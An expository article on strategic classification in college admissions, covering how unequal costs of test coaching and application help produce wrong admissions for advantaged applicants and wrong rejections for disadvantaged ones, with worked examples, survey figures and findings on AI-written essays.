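# Strategic classification in admissions: how the cost of raising a score burdens disadvantaged applicants

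## How admissions become a game when applicants can pay to raise their scores

Strategic classification is the study of decisions about people who know the decision rule and can spend money or effort to change what it measures. Computer scientists developed the field in the 2010s, partly out of work on spam filters, and college admissions became one of its standard examples. A college wants students who will do well, but it cannot observe that in advance, so it relies on *features*, the recorded facts about an applicant such as test scores, grades and essays. Applicants can work on their features, and some of that work costs money.

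Suppose a college judges applicants by one feature, a test score from 0 to 100, and admits everyone who scores at least 60. An applicant who would get 57 unaided buys a coaching course that drills her in the question format and when to guess. She scores 60 and is admitted. Raising an observed feature without becoming better qualified is called *manipulation*, and the money, time or effort she gives up for it is the *manipulation cost*. Her *true score* is 57, the score she would get without manipulation, and the *cutoff* is 60, the lowest observed score the college accepts. If only applicants with true scores of at least 60 are qualified, she is a *false positive*, an unqualified applicant whom the college admits. A *false negative* is a qualified applicant whom it rejects. The basic model assumes that coaching teaches no mathematics, though real coaching may teach some.

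### Who moves when

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, write the game down in a form that fits admissions closely. Their own illustration is preparation for the SAT, the American college entrance test. The college moves first and publishes a rule, f, which equals 1 for every observed score that wins admission and 0 for every other. Each applicant sees the rule and then picks an observed score y, no lower than her true score x. Her payoff is

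f(y) − [c(y) − c(x)]

where c works like a price list for scores, so that the bracket holds the price of getting from x to y. Admission is worth 1, which only fixes the unit: a cost of 0.3 means three tenths of what admission is worth to her. It follows that she pays only when paying turns a rejection into an admission, and only when the whole bill comes to less than 1. It also follows that she stops at the cutoff, since further points cost money and win nothing.

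In Hu and colleagues' model, the college incurs a penalty for admitting unqualified applicants and a possibly different one for rejecting qualified applicants. Whether an applicant is qualified depends on her true score, meaning her score before she pays to raise it.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees that move before choosing her own. The commitment matters because without it, the college could announce a cutoff of 60, notice an unusual number of applicants at exactly 60, and raise the cutoff slightly before sending out its letters. It would then turn away everyone who had paid to reach 60 and make almost no errors. This would work about once, because next year's applicants would not believe the announcement. A college that has to keep to its published rule must instead predict how applicants will respond and choose the rule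 accordingly.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, developed this order of play for email, with the spam filter as leader and the senders as followers. They sought to improve on two older approaches. The first assumes that the sender wants the filter to do as badly as possible. This is too pessimistic, because a spammer wants profit and gains nothing from the filter's other mistakes. It would be even more pessimistic for admissions, where a qualified applicant and the college want the same outcome. The second approach assumes that both sides choose at once, without seeing each other's move, which is no longer true when senders can probe the filter.

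They then trained filters on small samples of old mail and tested them on later mail from four collections. In significance tests across all four, their best Stackelberg filter beat ordinary logistic regression 57 times and lost 5 times. Against a filter designed for simultaneous moves, it won 16 times and lost 14. The experiment is therefore good evidence for anticipating the response, but rather weak evidence for one order of moves over another. In admissions, the argument for the order has to be based on what each side knows and when they know it.

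### One price for everyone

Suppose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the qualifying score is still 60, so 40 percent of applicants are qualified. Admission is worth 1, and each extra point costs every applicant 0.05, so nobody will pay for more than 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 points.

With the cutoff at 60, every applicant with a true score between 40 and 60 pays to raise her score to 60. The *effective threshold*, meaning the lowest true score from which applicants will reach the cutoff, is 40, and a fifth of all applicants are false positives. The college corrects for this by raising its cutoff by 20 points, to 80. An applicant with a true score of 72 then pays 0.40 for eight points and has a net gain of 0.60. One with a true score of 55 would have to pay 1.25 for 25 points, which is more than admission is worth to her, so she doesn't pay and the college rejects her. An applicant with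 a true score of exactly 60 would pay 1 and break even, and we assume that she does so.

| Cutoff | Effective threshold | False positives (share of all applicants) | False negatives (share of all applicants) | True scores of those who pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 20% | 0% | 40 to 60, all unqualified |
| 70 | 50 | 10% | 0% | 50 to 70, half of them qualified |
| 80 | 60 | 0% | 0% | 60 to 80, all qualified |
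| 90 | 70 | 0% | 10% | 70 to 90, all qualified |

With a cutoff of 80, the college makes no errors. It admits the same people it would have admitted with a cutoff of 60 if there were no coaching. But the last column changes. A fifth of applicants pay at each of these cutoffs, and at 80 all of those who pay are qualified, and they make up half of the qualified applicants. The college is accurate only because they pay, since it would reject any applicant between 60 and 80 who could not or would not buy the points. Researchers measure the average cost to qualified applicants separately, as *social burden*, because accuracy does not include it.

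Admissions differ from spam filtering in who has to react. In one of Brückner and Scheffer's runs, the simulated senders added about ten words to the average spam message and 0.3 to the average legitimate one, so honest senders hardly had to react to the filter. At an admissions cutoff of 80, only the applicants comparable to honest senders react.

Most colleges look at more than one number. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* that the same correction works for any weighted sum of features, provided each feature has a fixed price per point. An applicant will spend all her money on the feature that raises the sum most for each unit spent. Suppose a college adds the test score to half of an essay rating, and a test point costs 0.05 while an essay point costs 0.02. Spending 1 on the test raises the sum by 20, while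 spending it on the essay raises the sum by 25. Applicants therefore pay for essay help and spend nothing on the test, and the college has to raise its cutoff by 25.

### How general the correction is

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) asked how far a learning algorithm could apply this idea without knowing in advance who is qualified. Their first example also comes from admissions. The number of books in the parents' home is correlated with success at school, so a college might want to use it as a feature, but once parents learn that it counts, they can fill an attic with unread books.

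The books also illustrate the kind of cost for which the method works. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and going down costs nothing. A cost is *separable* if it has the form max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, where x is the applicant's original profile and y is the one she ends up with. Under such a cost, an applicant gets in if she can afford the cheapest profile that the college accepts. The college could therefore accept every profile with a c₂ at least as high as that one's, and exactly the same people would get in. So any rule, however complicated, is equivalent to a single cutoff on c₂.

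That makes the search easy. The algorithm takes past applicants whose qualification the college knows and tries one cutoff after another. For each cutoff, it works out who would reach it and counts the errors, then it keeps the cutoff with the fewest. Hardt and colleagues prove that with enough past applicants, the accuracy of this cutoff comes as close as one likes to the *strategic maximum*, the highest accuracy any rule could reach once people respond to it.

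The strategic maximum can be below 100 percent. It reaches 100 percent in the example above because an applicant's score determines both whether she is qualified and how much it costs her to reach the cutoff. If a qualified and an unqualified applicant can reach every accepted profile at the same cost, no published rule will separate them. The proof also assumes that all applicants face the same cost function. If a point costs one group more than another, no single cutoff can be raised by the right amount for both. Hardt and colleagues also show that for general cost functions, even those that behave like distances, getting very close to the strategic maximum is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

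They tested the algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site, half of them spam. It beat a standard linear classifier once they allowed even a little gaming, including when they deliberately gave it somewhat inaccurate costs. But the costs were their own rough guesses, and they calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing real ones. The experiment therefore tests the method under the model's assumptions and doesn't show whether people behave that way.

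### The assumptions about applicants

According to *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), the literature typically assumes that every applicant wants admission and faces the same cost function, which the college knows. That last assumption matters a good deal. If a point costs 0.04 but the college believes it costs 0.05, applicants will buy up to 25 points, the effective threshold at a cutoff of 80 falls to 55, and one applicant in twenty is a false positive.

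*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reports a larger failure on spam data. A classifier's accuracy fell from 81 percent when nobody responded to it to about 54 percent when people did, barely better than a coin toss on those data. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues, which assumed the wrong form for the costs, brought accuracy back up to about 69 percent. A method that used the right costs reached about 80 percent in most settings tested.

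Critics have worked most on the assumption that an applicant's qualification is fixed. Shrivastava and colleagues let a paid-for change raise the applicant's real chance of being qualified, and find that the most accurate cutoff on a single score then lies between the uncorrected and fully corrected cutoffs, which are 60 and 80 in the example. If every bought point is as good as an earned one, both cutoffs are free of errors, but 60 percent of applicants end up qualified and admitted at a cutoff of 60, compared with 40 percent at 80. Applicants may also be able to choose between real improvement and manipulation. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), they choose improvement when it costs little enough relative to manipulation, and manipulation alone when improvement is very expensive.

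*Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) describes the standard model of how people respond to a classifier as an idealised best response. In admissions, this means the applicant knows her true score and what each point will cost, and buys exactly as many points as she needs. A family paying for a course knows the fee but can only guess how many points it will add.

The college's freedom to set any cutoff and admit everyone who clears it is also unrealistic. Liu, Garg and Borgs (2022) object in *Strategic ranking* that colleges have limited places, so one applicant's gain can be another's loss, and that no real school aims for classification accuracy.

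### Formulas and predictive models in real admissions offices

The remaining assumption, that applicants know the rule, seems to fit American colleges only loosely. Recent reports mostly describe software that helps human readers. Dong, Garg and Dean, in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, mention a highly selective US college that uses coarse estimates from a predictive model to group and order applications before people read them. Virginia Tech (2025), which had 57,622 first-year applications for fall 2025, announced that it would pair human essay reviewers with its own AI model. The University of North Carolina uses AI to produce data points on essays and transcripts and has trained people evaluate every application, according to the university's website as quoted by Fortune (2025).

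Bloomberg's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reports that admissions departments across the country, including the California Institute of Technology's, are turning to AI to review essays and transcripts. The Association of American Medical Colleges' article *AI will now read your medical school application* describes a New York medical school where an AI system does the first screening of about 5,000 applications a year.

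Outsiders know little about how these systems weigh different factors. MLex's *US lawmakers query College Board over enrollment management software* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the heads of the House and Senate Judiciary committees asked the College Board, which runs the SAT, about nonpublic algorithms in admissions and financial aid. The House Committee on Education and Workforce (2026) raised the subject in a September letter to Congress's audit office, noting that some schools say AI only supplements human review.

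Applicants can still game a rule that is kept secret. Hardt and colleagues point out that a hidden rule can leak, and that outsiders can often infer it from past decisions. Even without the exact formula, applicants know that a higher test score helps. But they do not know where the cutoff is, so some will presumably buy more points than they need and others will pay and still fall short.

Admission to New York City high schools is closer to the textbook game because many of the selection rules are known. In the 2024–2025 application year, the city's education department began simulating these rules to tell students whether their chance at a school was low, medium or high. Dong and colleagues note that an applicant's result still depends on who else applies.

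## Unequal access to test preparation and application help

In the example so far, an extra point costs every applicant 0.05, where admission is worth 1. Real families differ in money, free time and knowledge of the process, and Hu and colleagues show why a model can fold all of this into the price of a point. An applicant who could buy her way from x up to an accepted score y does so if

v(admitted) − v(rejected) ≥ u(c(y) − c(x))

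Here v is the value she places on each outcome, c(y) − c(x) is the bill in money or hours, and u converts the bill into what it means to her to pay it. Undoing u on both sides gives

c(y) − c(x) ≤ k, where k = u⁻¹(v(admitted) − v(rejected))

so k is the largest bill she would accept. Dividing the bill by k gives her price in units of admission. Say a point costs $50 for everyone. A family that would spend up to $1,000 on getting in then faces a price of 0.05 per point and can buy 20 points. A family that would go no higher than $500 faces a price of 0.10 and can buy 10. From here on, the first family belongs to group A, the advantaged group, and the second to group B.

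Hu and colleagues require only that raising a score by any given amount cost B at least as much as A, and the difference can come from c, u or v. A student with an evening job gives up wages for every hour of practice. A student whose parents never applied to college has to find out what colleges look for. In *Factors Shaping College Investment and Enrollment Gaps*, Bulman and Cunha (2021) also count entrance exams, application fees and the work of learning how to apply as costs. They expect learning how to apply to cost less for students with more educated parents or good counselling.

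The algebra doesn't guarantee that B has the higher k. If admission would change a poor applicant's life more than a rich one's, her v is larger, which offsets some of the pain of paying. k also doesn't capture budget limits. A family with $300 in the bank and no credit cannot spend $500, however much it values admission.

### Who buys help

Brookings' *Exam ready* (2025) lists prices of $159 to $397 for self-guided commercial online courses, and $175 to $364 an hour for private SAT tutoring from the Princeton Review. The number of private tutoring centres in the United States rose from 3,000 in 1997 to 10,000 in 2022, mostly in places where incomes and parents' education are high.

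Brookings analysed a nationally representative 2012 survey of students in the spring of their junior year of high school. By then, 69 percent of students in the top fifth by socioeconomic status had taken a test preparation course, the SAT or ACT, or both, compared with 56 percent in the next fifth and a little under half in the lower three. The figure was 65 percent for Asian American and Pacific Islander students, 56 percent for Black students, 55 percent for white students and 47 percent for Hispanic students. These figures are only a rough guide to coaching because they combine preparing for the test with taking it. Inside Higher Ed reported on an older study that counted only courses and found that 30 percent of East Asian American students had taken one, compared with 15 percent of other Asian students and 10 percent of white students.

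Money can't be the whole explanation, because good preparation is now available free. Since 2015 the College Board has offered a free SAT course with Khan Academy, a nonprofit teaching site, but only 10 percent of students practised on it for six hours or more. When ACT, Inc. gave randomly chosen students free access to its own online course, over half never opened it, and those who did studied for 2.1 hours on average. About half of the students who paid $39.95 for the same course never opened it. Even when a course is free, students still need time to study and someone to keep them at it.

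Help with the rest of the application costs more. The head of IECA, a trade association of private admissions consultants, told the Yale Daily News that the average consultant charges $4,000 to $6,000 for two years and that most clients are "middle to professional class". According to Education Week (2024), nearly a quarter of the students admitted to Harvard's class of 2027 had paid a consultant. An older survey publicised by IECA found that over a quarter of 1,264 students with fairly high test scores had done so. IECA has an interest in the survey's result, and neither group represents applicants in general.

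### What coaching adds to a score

Before-and-after comparisons exaggerate the effect of coaching, because scores tend to rise on a second attempt anyway and students who sign up for a course differ from those who don't. The College Board's reports on the Khan Academy course, which Brookings reviews, illustrate the problem. In 2017 the Board associated six to eight hours of use with a 90-point gain from the PSAT, a preliminary version of the test, to the student's last SAT. In 2020 it compared students who had used the course for at least six hours with students who had not used it, and found a 21-point difference.

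Other studies that try to compare like with like arrive at similar numbers, on a scale from 400 to 1600:

- Powers and Rock (1999) put the effect of commercial courses on the maths section at 13 to 18 points, as *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* reports.
- Hansen (2004) matched coached with uncoached students who took the test in 1995–96 and found a gain of 27 points, according to the blog post *SAT Coaching*.
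- Buchmann, Condron and Roscigno, in *Shadow Education, American Style*, used a national survey with many controls and estimated gains of 26 points from a high-school course, 30 from a private course and 37 from a private tutor.

Randomised trials would be better evidence, but they are few and mostly old. Brookings describes one in which a six-week vocabulary program raised verbal scores by about 40 points, but the test relied on vocabulary far more then than it does today. In another, nine weeks of computerised coaching had no significant effect, though the sample was small. The ACT trial also found no effect, as one would expect given how little the students studied.

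A few results are much larger. FairTest, which campaigns against heavy reliance on standardised tests, reports in *Redux* that a teacher named Kaplan coached 34 students over six summers, with 20 hours of classes and at least seven of individual tutoring. Their maths scores rose by 78 points, compared with 15 in a control group. Intensive teaching may produce gains this large, but the sample was small and Kaplan was evaluating his own course. In the study Inside Higher Ed covered, East Asian American students gained 68.8 points after a course and white students 12.3, so gains may differ widely between groups even when the average is 30. Private tutoring had hardly any effect in that study, which conflicts with the 37-point gain Buchmann and colleagues found. Brookings found no rigorous evaluation of the expensive one-to-one packages.

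### How much of the income gap coaching could explain

Students from richer families score far higher. Brookings cites the research group Opportunity Insights, which found that test takers from the top fifth of family incomes were eight times as likely to reach 1300 as those from the bottom fifth. If 20 percent of the top group and 2.5 percent of the bottom group reach 1300, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200, the two averages are roughly 224 points apart.

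If every student in the top fifth had gained 30 points from coaching and nobody in the bottom fifth had gained any, coaching would explain 13 percent of the score gap between them. Without coaching, the top group would still be about 6.4 times as likely as the bottom group to reach 1300. In reality, some students in both groups take coaching. If the shares who take it differ by 20 percentage points, roughly the difference in the 2012 survey, a 30-point gain from coaching explains 6 points of the gap, or less than 3 percent. If everyone at the top and no one at the bottom gained Kaplan's 63 points, coaching would explain 28 percent.

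Brookings also concludes that coaching probably accounts for a small share of the class gap. Coaching can hardly explain the difference between average scores of 1082 for white students and 908 for Black students in 2023 either, since the two groups prepared at about the same rate in 2012. But the calculation covers only what companies sell as test preparation, not years of better schooling or private lessons in ordinary subjects. *Are Large Admissions Test Coaching Effects Widespread*, which follows 120,384 students through the PSAT and SAT from ninth to twelfth grade, finds that socioeconomic status is related to how much their scores rise. Coaching or better teaching in those years could produce that pattern.

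The running example shows the direction of the effects, but it greatly exaggerates what a typical course does. Group A applicants in the example can raise their scores by 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is equivalent to 240 SAT points. The measured gain of 30 SAT points is 2.5 points on that scale, though it will still decide some cases close to a cutoff.

### Whether preparation is learning

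Coaching may improve students' skills as well as their scores, contrary to the assumption so far. A student who practises algebra for the SAT, for example, may end up knowing more algebra. Inside Higher Ed reported some evidence for this from an experiment in which one group of college freshmen had nine hours of coaching for a timed essay test and a control group had none. Coached students who had done badly the first time gained an average of 3 points on a 12-point scale. They also did better on essays of the sort that freshmen write for their courses, so some of their gain was real improvement in writing.

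*Effects of Coaching on the Validity of the SAT* distinguishes gains from familiarity with the test, gains from better reasoning and comprehension, and gains from tricks that work only on the test. If coaching taught only tricks, coached students should earn lower first-year grades than uncoached students with the same score, but the SAT could still predict grades nearly as well as before. Suppose half of all test takers, chosen at random, each gain 30 points without any gain in ability. This adds 225 to a score variance of 40,000 and weakens the correlation between scores and grades by about 0.3 percent. Determining whether coaching taught only tricks would require comparing the grades of coached and uncoached students with equal scores, and even if it did, their grades should differ only by the amount that 30 SAT points would predict.

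Whether students learn or just raise their scores also depends on the admissions rule. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2020) model a person who divides her effort among activities, some of which improve her while others only improve her scores. The evaluator sees only the scores. Suppose an hour of drilling adds 3 points to a test score and nothing to the school grade, while an hour of studying mathematics adds 2 points to each. If a college looks only at the test, drilling is the better use of the hour. If it adds the two numbers together, studying is better, because it adds 4 points to the total and drilling adds 3. Under this approach, a college should choose its weights so that the effort it wants from students is also what most improves their chances of admission.

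In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, each action has a fixed cost and an uncertain effect on the score. Improvement costs more than manipulation but tends to raise the score further, and it always makes the applicant qualified. Suppose the cutoff is 80. For group A, manipulation costs 0.2 and adds 0 to 10 points, while improvement costs 0.4 and adds 10 to 20, with all amounts in each range equally likely. An applicant at 79 manipulates, because she will probably get in that way and it costs less. An applicant at 70 improves, because that guarantees admission and manipulation gives her no chance. Overall, applicants between 64 and 78 improve, those between 78 and 80 manipulate, and those below 64 do nothing.

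If both costs double for group B, only applicants between 68 and 76 improve, and everyone from 76 to 80 manipulates. The higher costs harm group B by discouraging applicants who would have become qualified and by leading some near the cutoff to manipulate their scores instead of studying. The model assumes that everyone can afford either action, so a limited budget would presumably make the harm worse.

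*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* proves, under several conditions on scores and costs, that colleges anticipating gaming set a higher cutoff, and that this leads more applicants to improve when the cost of improving is low enough. Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, model unqualified students who either cheat or study without knowing what score they will get. Studying may fail, and the college may catch cheats. If the chance that studying succeeds and the chance of catching a cheat add up to at least 1, more students cheat as the cutoff rises, because near the top of the scale neither action helps much and studying loses its advantage. Raising the cutoff can evidently encourage or discourage learning, depending on how high it already is and what studying achieves.

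### Unequal knowledge of the rule

A family can also waste money on improving the wrong things. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, by Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, studies applicants who see only a noisy signal of the weights in a scoring rule, where the noise is random with standard deviation σ. *Naive* applicants treat the signal as the true weights. *Bayesian* applicants start from a prior belief about the weights, with standard deviation γ, and move a fraction γ²/(γ² + σ²) of the way towards the signal, so they move less when the signal is noisier.

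In an example with a single feature, the true weight is 1, and raising the feature by d points costs d²/2 for group A and d² for group B. With full knowledge, applicants in group A raise the feature by 1 point and those in group B by half a point. The table gives the average net benefit (the gain in score minus the cost) for Bayesian applicants whose prior is right on average and has γ = 1.

| Noise σ | Naive A | Naive B | Bayesian A | Bayesian B |
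|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 2 | −1.50 | −0.75 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Naive applicants in group A lose more from noise than those in group B because their lower costs lead them to make larger mistakes. At σ = 1, the gap in net benefit disappears, but only because both groups have lost everything they could have gained. Bayesian applicants never do that badly. The gap in net benefit between Bayesian applicants in the two groups is smallest at a moderate level of noise, because a very noisy signal hardly influences them. Among naive applicants, the gap in average score gains is the same at every level of noise.

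The table gives both groups the same information, but in admissions the group with higher costs often knows less as well, so secrecy can still be unfair. Suppose A's prior is right on average, while B initially assumes that the feature counts for nothing. With no further information, A gains 1 point of score on average and B gains nothing. Full disclosure raises B's gain to half a point, the most her higher costs allow, and so halves the gap. Avasarala and colleagues prove that if costs are equal and only knowledge differs, full disclosure eliminates the gap in scores. Their model has no cutoff and every extra point is worth something, so it is a better fit for a college that ranks applicants than for one with a pass mark.

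### Generative AI and the application essay

Chatbots can now do some of an essay consultant's work for little or no money. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. Although the program forbade AI-written essays, detection software classed at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 56 percent of applicants in the 2025 cycle (69 percent of international applicants and 39 percent of domestic ones). Essay quality rose after ChatGPT's release, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, and it rose most for international applicants. Chatbots seem to have reduced the effort and money needed to produce polished English, which helped the applicants who had found it hardest.

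The evidence on how AI use varies with income is less clear. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) analysed 81,663 applications to a selective American university, using fee waivers as a sign of low income. It estimated that in the 2024 cycle, AI text made up 10.2 percent of the average essay from applicants with waivers and 8.0 percent from the rest. About 40 percent of each group showed no sign of AI, so the difference came from heavier use among those who used it. GradPilot (2026), a company blog, reports the opposite pattern from a survey, in which the applicants with most to gain from a free assistant used it least. Both findings can be right, because a survey also counts brainstorming, which leaves no trace in the text, and applicants may not admit to AI use that a detector finds.

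Researchers cannot tell from an essay whether its author paid for a better AI model, so text detection cannot measure the effect of paid tools. Lee and colleagues treat the tools as largely free and look for remaining inequality in how applicants use them. Among applicants whose essays showed signs of AI, those with fee waivers wrote slightly shorter essays with a less varied vocabulary.

Applicants also seem to be penalised for using AI. Isley and colleagues compared applicants with similar files in the 2023 and 2024 cycles and found that each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission 1.5 percentage points lower, or about 3.5 points lower for the typical user. Among essays of equal quality, the difference was 2.6 points per essay. The admissions office did not run detection software, but in an experiment its staff could often recognise AI writing, and they gave lower marks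 to essays they suspected were written with AI.

Lee and colleagues find that using AI in essays carries a heavier penalty for poorer applicants. Among applicants with the same credentials, those whose essays are 13 percent AI text have lower odds of admission than non-users, by 22 percent with a fee waiver and 11 percent without one. At each group's average, the chance of admission falls from 12.3 percent to about 9.9 with a waiver and from 26.3 to about 24.1 without. The gap between the groups looks larger in odds than in percentage points, since both lose a little over two points, but poorer applicants lose a much larger share of their chances. Both studies are observational. Lee and colleagues' detector also registered 3 to 5 percent AI text in essays written before ChatGPT, so part of the penalty may fall on generic prose.

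Meanwhile, colleges can learn less about applicants from their essays than they once could. Lee and colleagues found that essays from richer and poorer applicants differed in vocabulary and complexity in 2020 but had largely converged by 2024. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) reports on models trained to predict an applicant's background from her essay. The models attributed 74 to 90 percent of AI-written essays to applicants with college-educated parents, although only about half of the real applicants had such parents. A chatbot thus gives everyone something like group A's prose. Once polished writing takes almost no effort, it no longer helps a college tell applicants apart. If the college then puts more weight on test scores, the unequal cost of raising them will matter more.

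## How unequal costs produce wrong admissions and wrong rejections

If raising a score by a point costs group B more than group A, no single increase in the cutoff cancels the effect of coaching in both groups. Hu and colleagues work out what a college does in that case. They begin with admission based on a single score, and note that in Australia, Brazil and China one exam is often the only measure of applicants' quality that counts.

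### The perfect cutoff for each group

Write c_m(x) for the price list that group m faces, where m is A or B, and τ_m for the true score at which its members count as qualified. The *cost condition* is that for any two scores x ≤ y,

c_A(y) − c_A(x) ≤ c_B(y) − c_B(x)

so that no stretch of the scale is cheaper for B than for A.

Suppose first that only group m applies. The college wants an applicant with a true score of exactly τ_m to get in and everyone below her to stay out. She will pay up to 1 for admission, so the highest score she would buy is the y at which c_m(y) − c_m(τ_m) = 1. The college sets its cutoff there:

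σ_m = c_m⁻¹(c_m(τ_m) + 1)

Applicants with a lower true score don't try to reach σ_m because it would cost them more than 1, while those with a higher true score reach it for less than 1.

In the running example, applicants in both groups qualify at a score of 60, and each point costs 0.05 for group A and 0.10 for group B. Counting from zero, a score of 60 therefore costs 3 for A and 6 for B. The perfect cutoff for each group is the score that costs 1 more than that, which is 80 for A and 70 for B.

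A's perfect cutoff is always at least as high as B's. If raising a score from 60 to 70 costs a B applicant 1, then under the cost condition it costs an A applicant 1 or less. A's *reach*, the most points an applicant will add to her score, is therefore at least as large as B's from the same starting score.

A college that wants to avoid both wrong admissions and wrong rejections will therefore set its cutoff between 70 and 80. At 65, it would admit unqualified applicants from both groups, and raising the cutoff to 70 would prevent some of those errors without rejecting anyone qualified. At 85, it would reject qualified applicants from both groups, and lowering the cutoff to 80 would let some of them in without admitting anyone unqualified. Hu and colleagues call the cutoffs from σ_B to σ_A *undominated*. The best choice among them depends on how much the college minds each kind of error.

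### Who gets in at each cutoff

To find the effective threshold for a group, run the calculation backwards from the published cutoff σ:

ℓ_m(σ) = max{0, c_m⁻¹(c_m(σ) − 1)}

With constant prices, a group's effective threshold is the cutoff minus the group's reach. A cutoff of 75 therefore gives an effective threshold of 55 for A and 65 for B.

| Cutoff | Effective threshold, A | Effective threshold, B | Errors in A (share of A) | Errors in B (share of B) | Errors (share of all applicants) |
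|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 45 | 55 | 15% wrongly admitted | 5% wrongly admitted | 10% |
| 70 | 50 | 60 | 10% wrongly admitted | none | 5% |
| 75 | 55 | 65 | 5% wrongly admitted | 5% wrongly rejected | 5% |
| 80 | 60 | 70 | none | 10% wrongly rejected | 5% |
| 85 | 65 | 75 | 5% wrongly rejected | 15% wrongly rejected | 10% |

At a cutoff of 75, an unqualified A applicant with a true score of 57 adds 18 points to their score at a cost of 0.90 and gets in. A qualified B applicant with a true score of 63 needs only 12 more points, but they would cost her 1.20, so she doesn't raise her score and the college rejects her. At a cutoff of 80, the college makes no mistakes about A, but its *recall* for B, the share of qualified applicants whom it admits, falls to 75 percent. At every cutoff in the table, the admission rate for A is 10 percentage points higher than the rate for B.

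The total number of errors is the same at every cutoff from 70 to 80, so a college that only counts errors has no reason to prefer one over another. A college more worried about admitting unqualified students chooses 80, while one more worried about missing qualified students chooses 70. The choice also depends on the sizes of the groups. If A makes up 80 percent of applicants, errors affect 8 percent of all applicants at a cutoff of 70 and 2 percent at 80, so a college that only counts errors picks 80, and all of its errors are rejections of qualified B applicants.

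Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, prove a similar result for true scores that follow a bell curve. If two groups are equally qualified and their costs differ moderately, the single cutoff with the best overall accuracy is less accurate for the smaller group, whether that group's costs are higher or lower. They describe this as a disadvantage in both cases, but the effects on applicants are very different, since the cutoff admits too many people from a low-cost minority and too few from a high-cost one.

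### Why the errors run in one direction

Both groups have the same true scores in the running example, so the pattern comes from the order of the effective thresholds, not from ability. If a B applicant can reach a score at a cost of 1, an A applicant with the same true score can reach it at a cost of 1 or less, so A's effective threshold is at or below B's at any cutoff. One published cutoff becomes two thresholds on true scores, which the college cannot set separately. With an undominated cutoff, the qualifying score lies between them or on one of them. Every error in A is then a wrong admission and every error in B is a wrong rejection, which is why Hu and colleagues describe the outcome as reinforcing the inequality that produced it.

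They also allow B's qualifying score to be lower than A's, but not higher, because scores may understate what disadvantaged students can do even before anyone pays for coaching. If B applicants qualify at 55 or above, B's perfect cutoff drops to 65 and the undominated range grows to 15 points. A cutoff of 75 then wrongly rejects 10 percent of B instead of 5 percent.

The result would not hold under the opposite assumption. If B applicants needed a true score of 70 to do as well at college as A applicants with 60, a cutoff of 80 would produce no wrong admissions or rejections in either group. So the argument depends on the factual claim that a given true score indicates at least as much preparation in B as in A.

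The theorem determines the direction of the errors but not their number. If A gained only the 2.5 points that ordinary coaching seems to add on the example's scale, and B gained nothing, the perfect cutoffs would be 62.5 for A and 60 for B, and the errors would affect 1.25 percent of all applicants.

### How the shape of the costs moves the cutoff

So far, raising a score by one point has cost the same anywhere on the scale. Hu and colleagues also consider costs that vary with the score. They assume that A's costs are a fixed fraction of B's, true scores are uniformly distributed, the groups are equal in size, and the college weighs both kinds of error equally. The table applies their result to three cost schedules. In each, B's perfect cutoff is 70 and A's costs are half of B's.

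| Price of a point | B's list c_B(x) | A's perfect cutoff | Errors at B's perfect cutoff | Errors at A's perfect cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as scores rise (concave) | 1.61√x | 80.8 | 9.2% of A wrongly admitted | 10% of B wrongly rejected |
| Constant (affine) | 0.10x | 80 | 10% of A wrongly admitted | 10% of B wrongly rejected |
| Rises with the score (convex) | x²/1300 | 78.7 | 12% of A wrongly admitted | 10% of B wrongly rejected |

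The errors fall between the two groups' effective thresholds, so the college chooses the cutoff that makes this gap narrowest. With convex costs, each extra point costs more near the top, so a high cutoff limits how far either group can raise its scores and brings the thresholds closer together. The college therefore chooses the cutoff that classifies group A perfectly. With concave costs, each extra point costs less near the top, so a high cutoff widens the gap and the college chooses the cutoff that classifies group B perfectly. If the cost per point is constant, the college is indifferent between the two cutoffs.

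Convex costs seem more plausible, since the last few points on a test are usually the hardest to gain, although Hu and colleagues have no data on this. If costs are convex, the college will favour the cutoff at which B bears all the errors. The distribution of scores can also lead the college to favour that cutoff. Suppose each group's cost per point is constant but true scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. A cutoff of 70 wrongly admits A applicants with true scores between 50 and 60, about 19 percent of the group. A cutoff of 80 wrongly rejects B applicants with true scores between 60 and 70, about 15 percent of the group. The college therefore makes fewer errors at 80. The same will usually be true of a selective college, whose qualifying score is well above the average.

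### Several features

When a college weighs several features, an applicant raises only the one with the highest ratio g_i/c_i, where g_i is the feature's weight and c_i is the cost of raising it by one point. Groups that face different costs may therefore raise different features.

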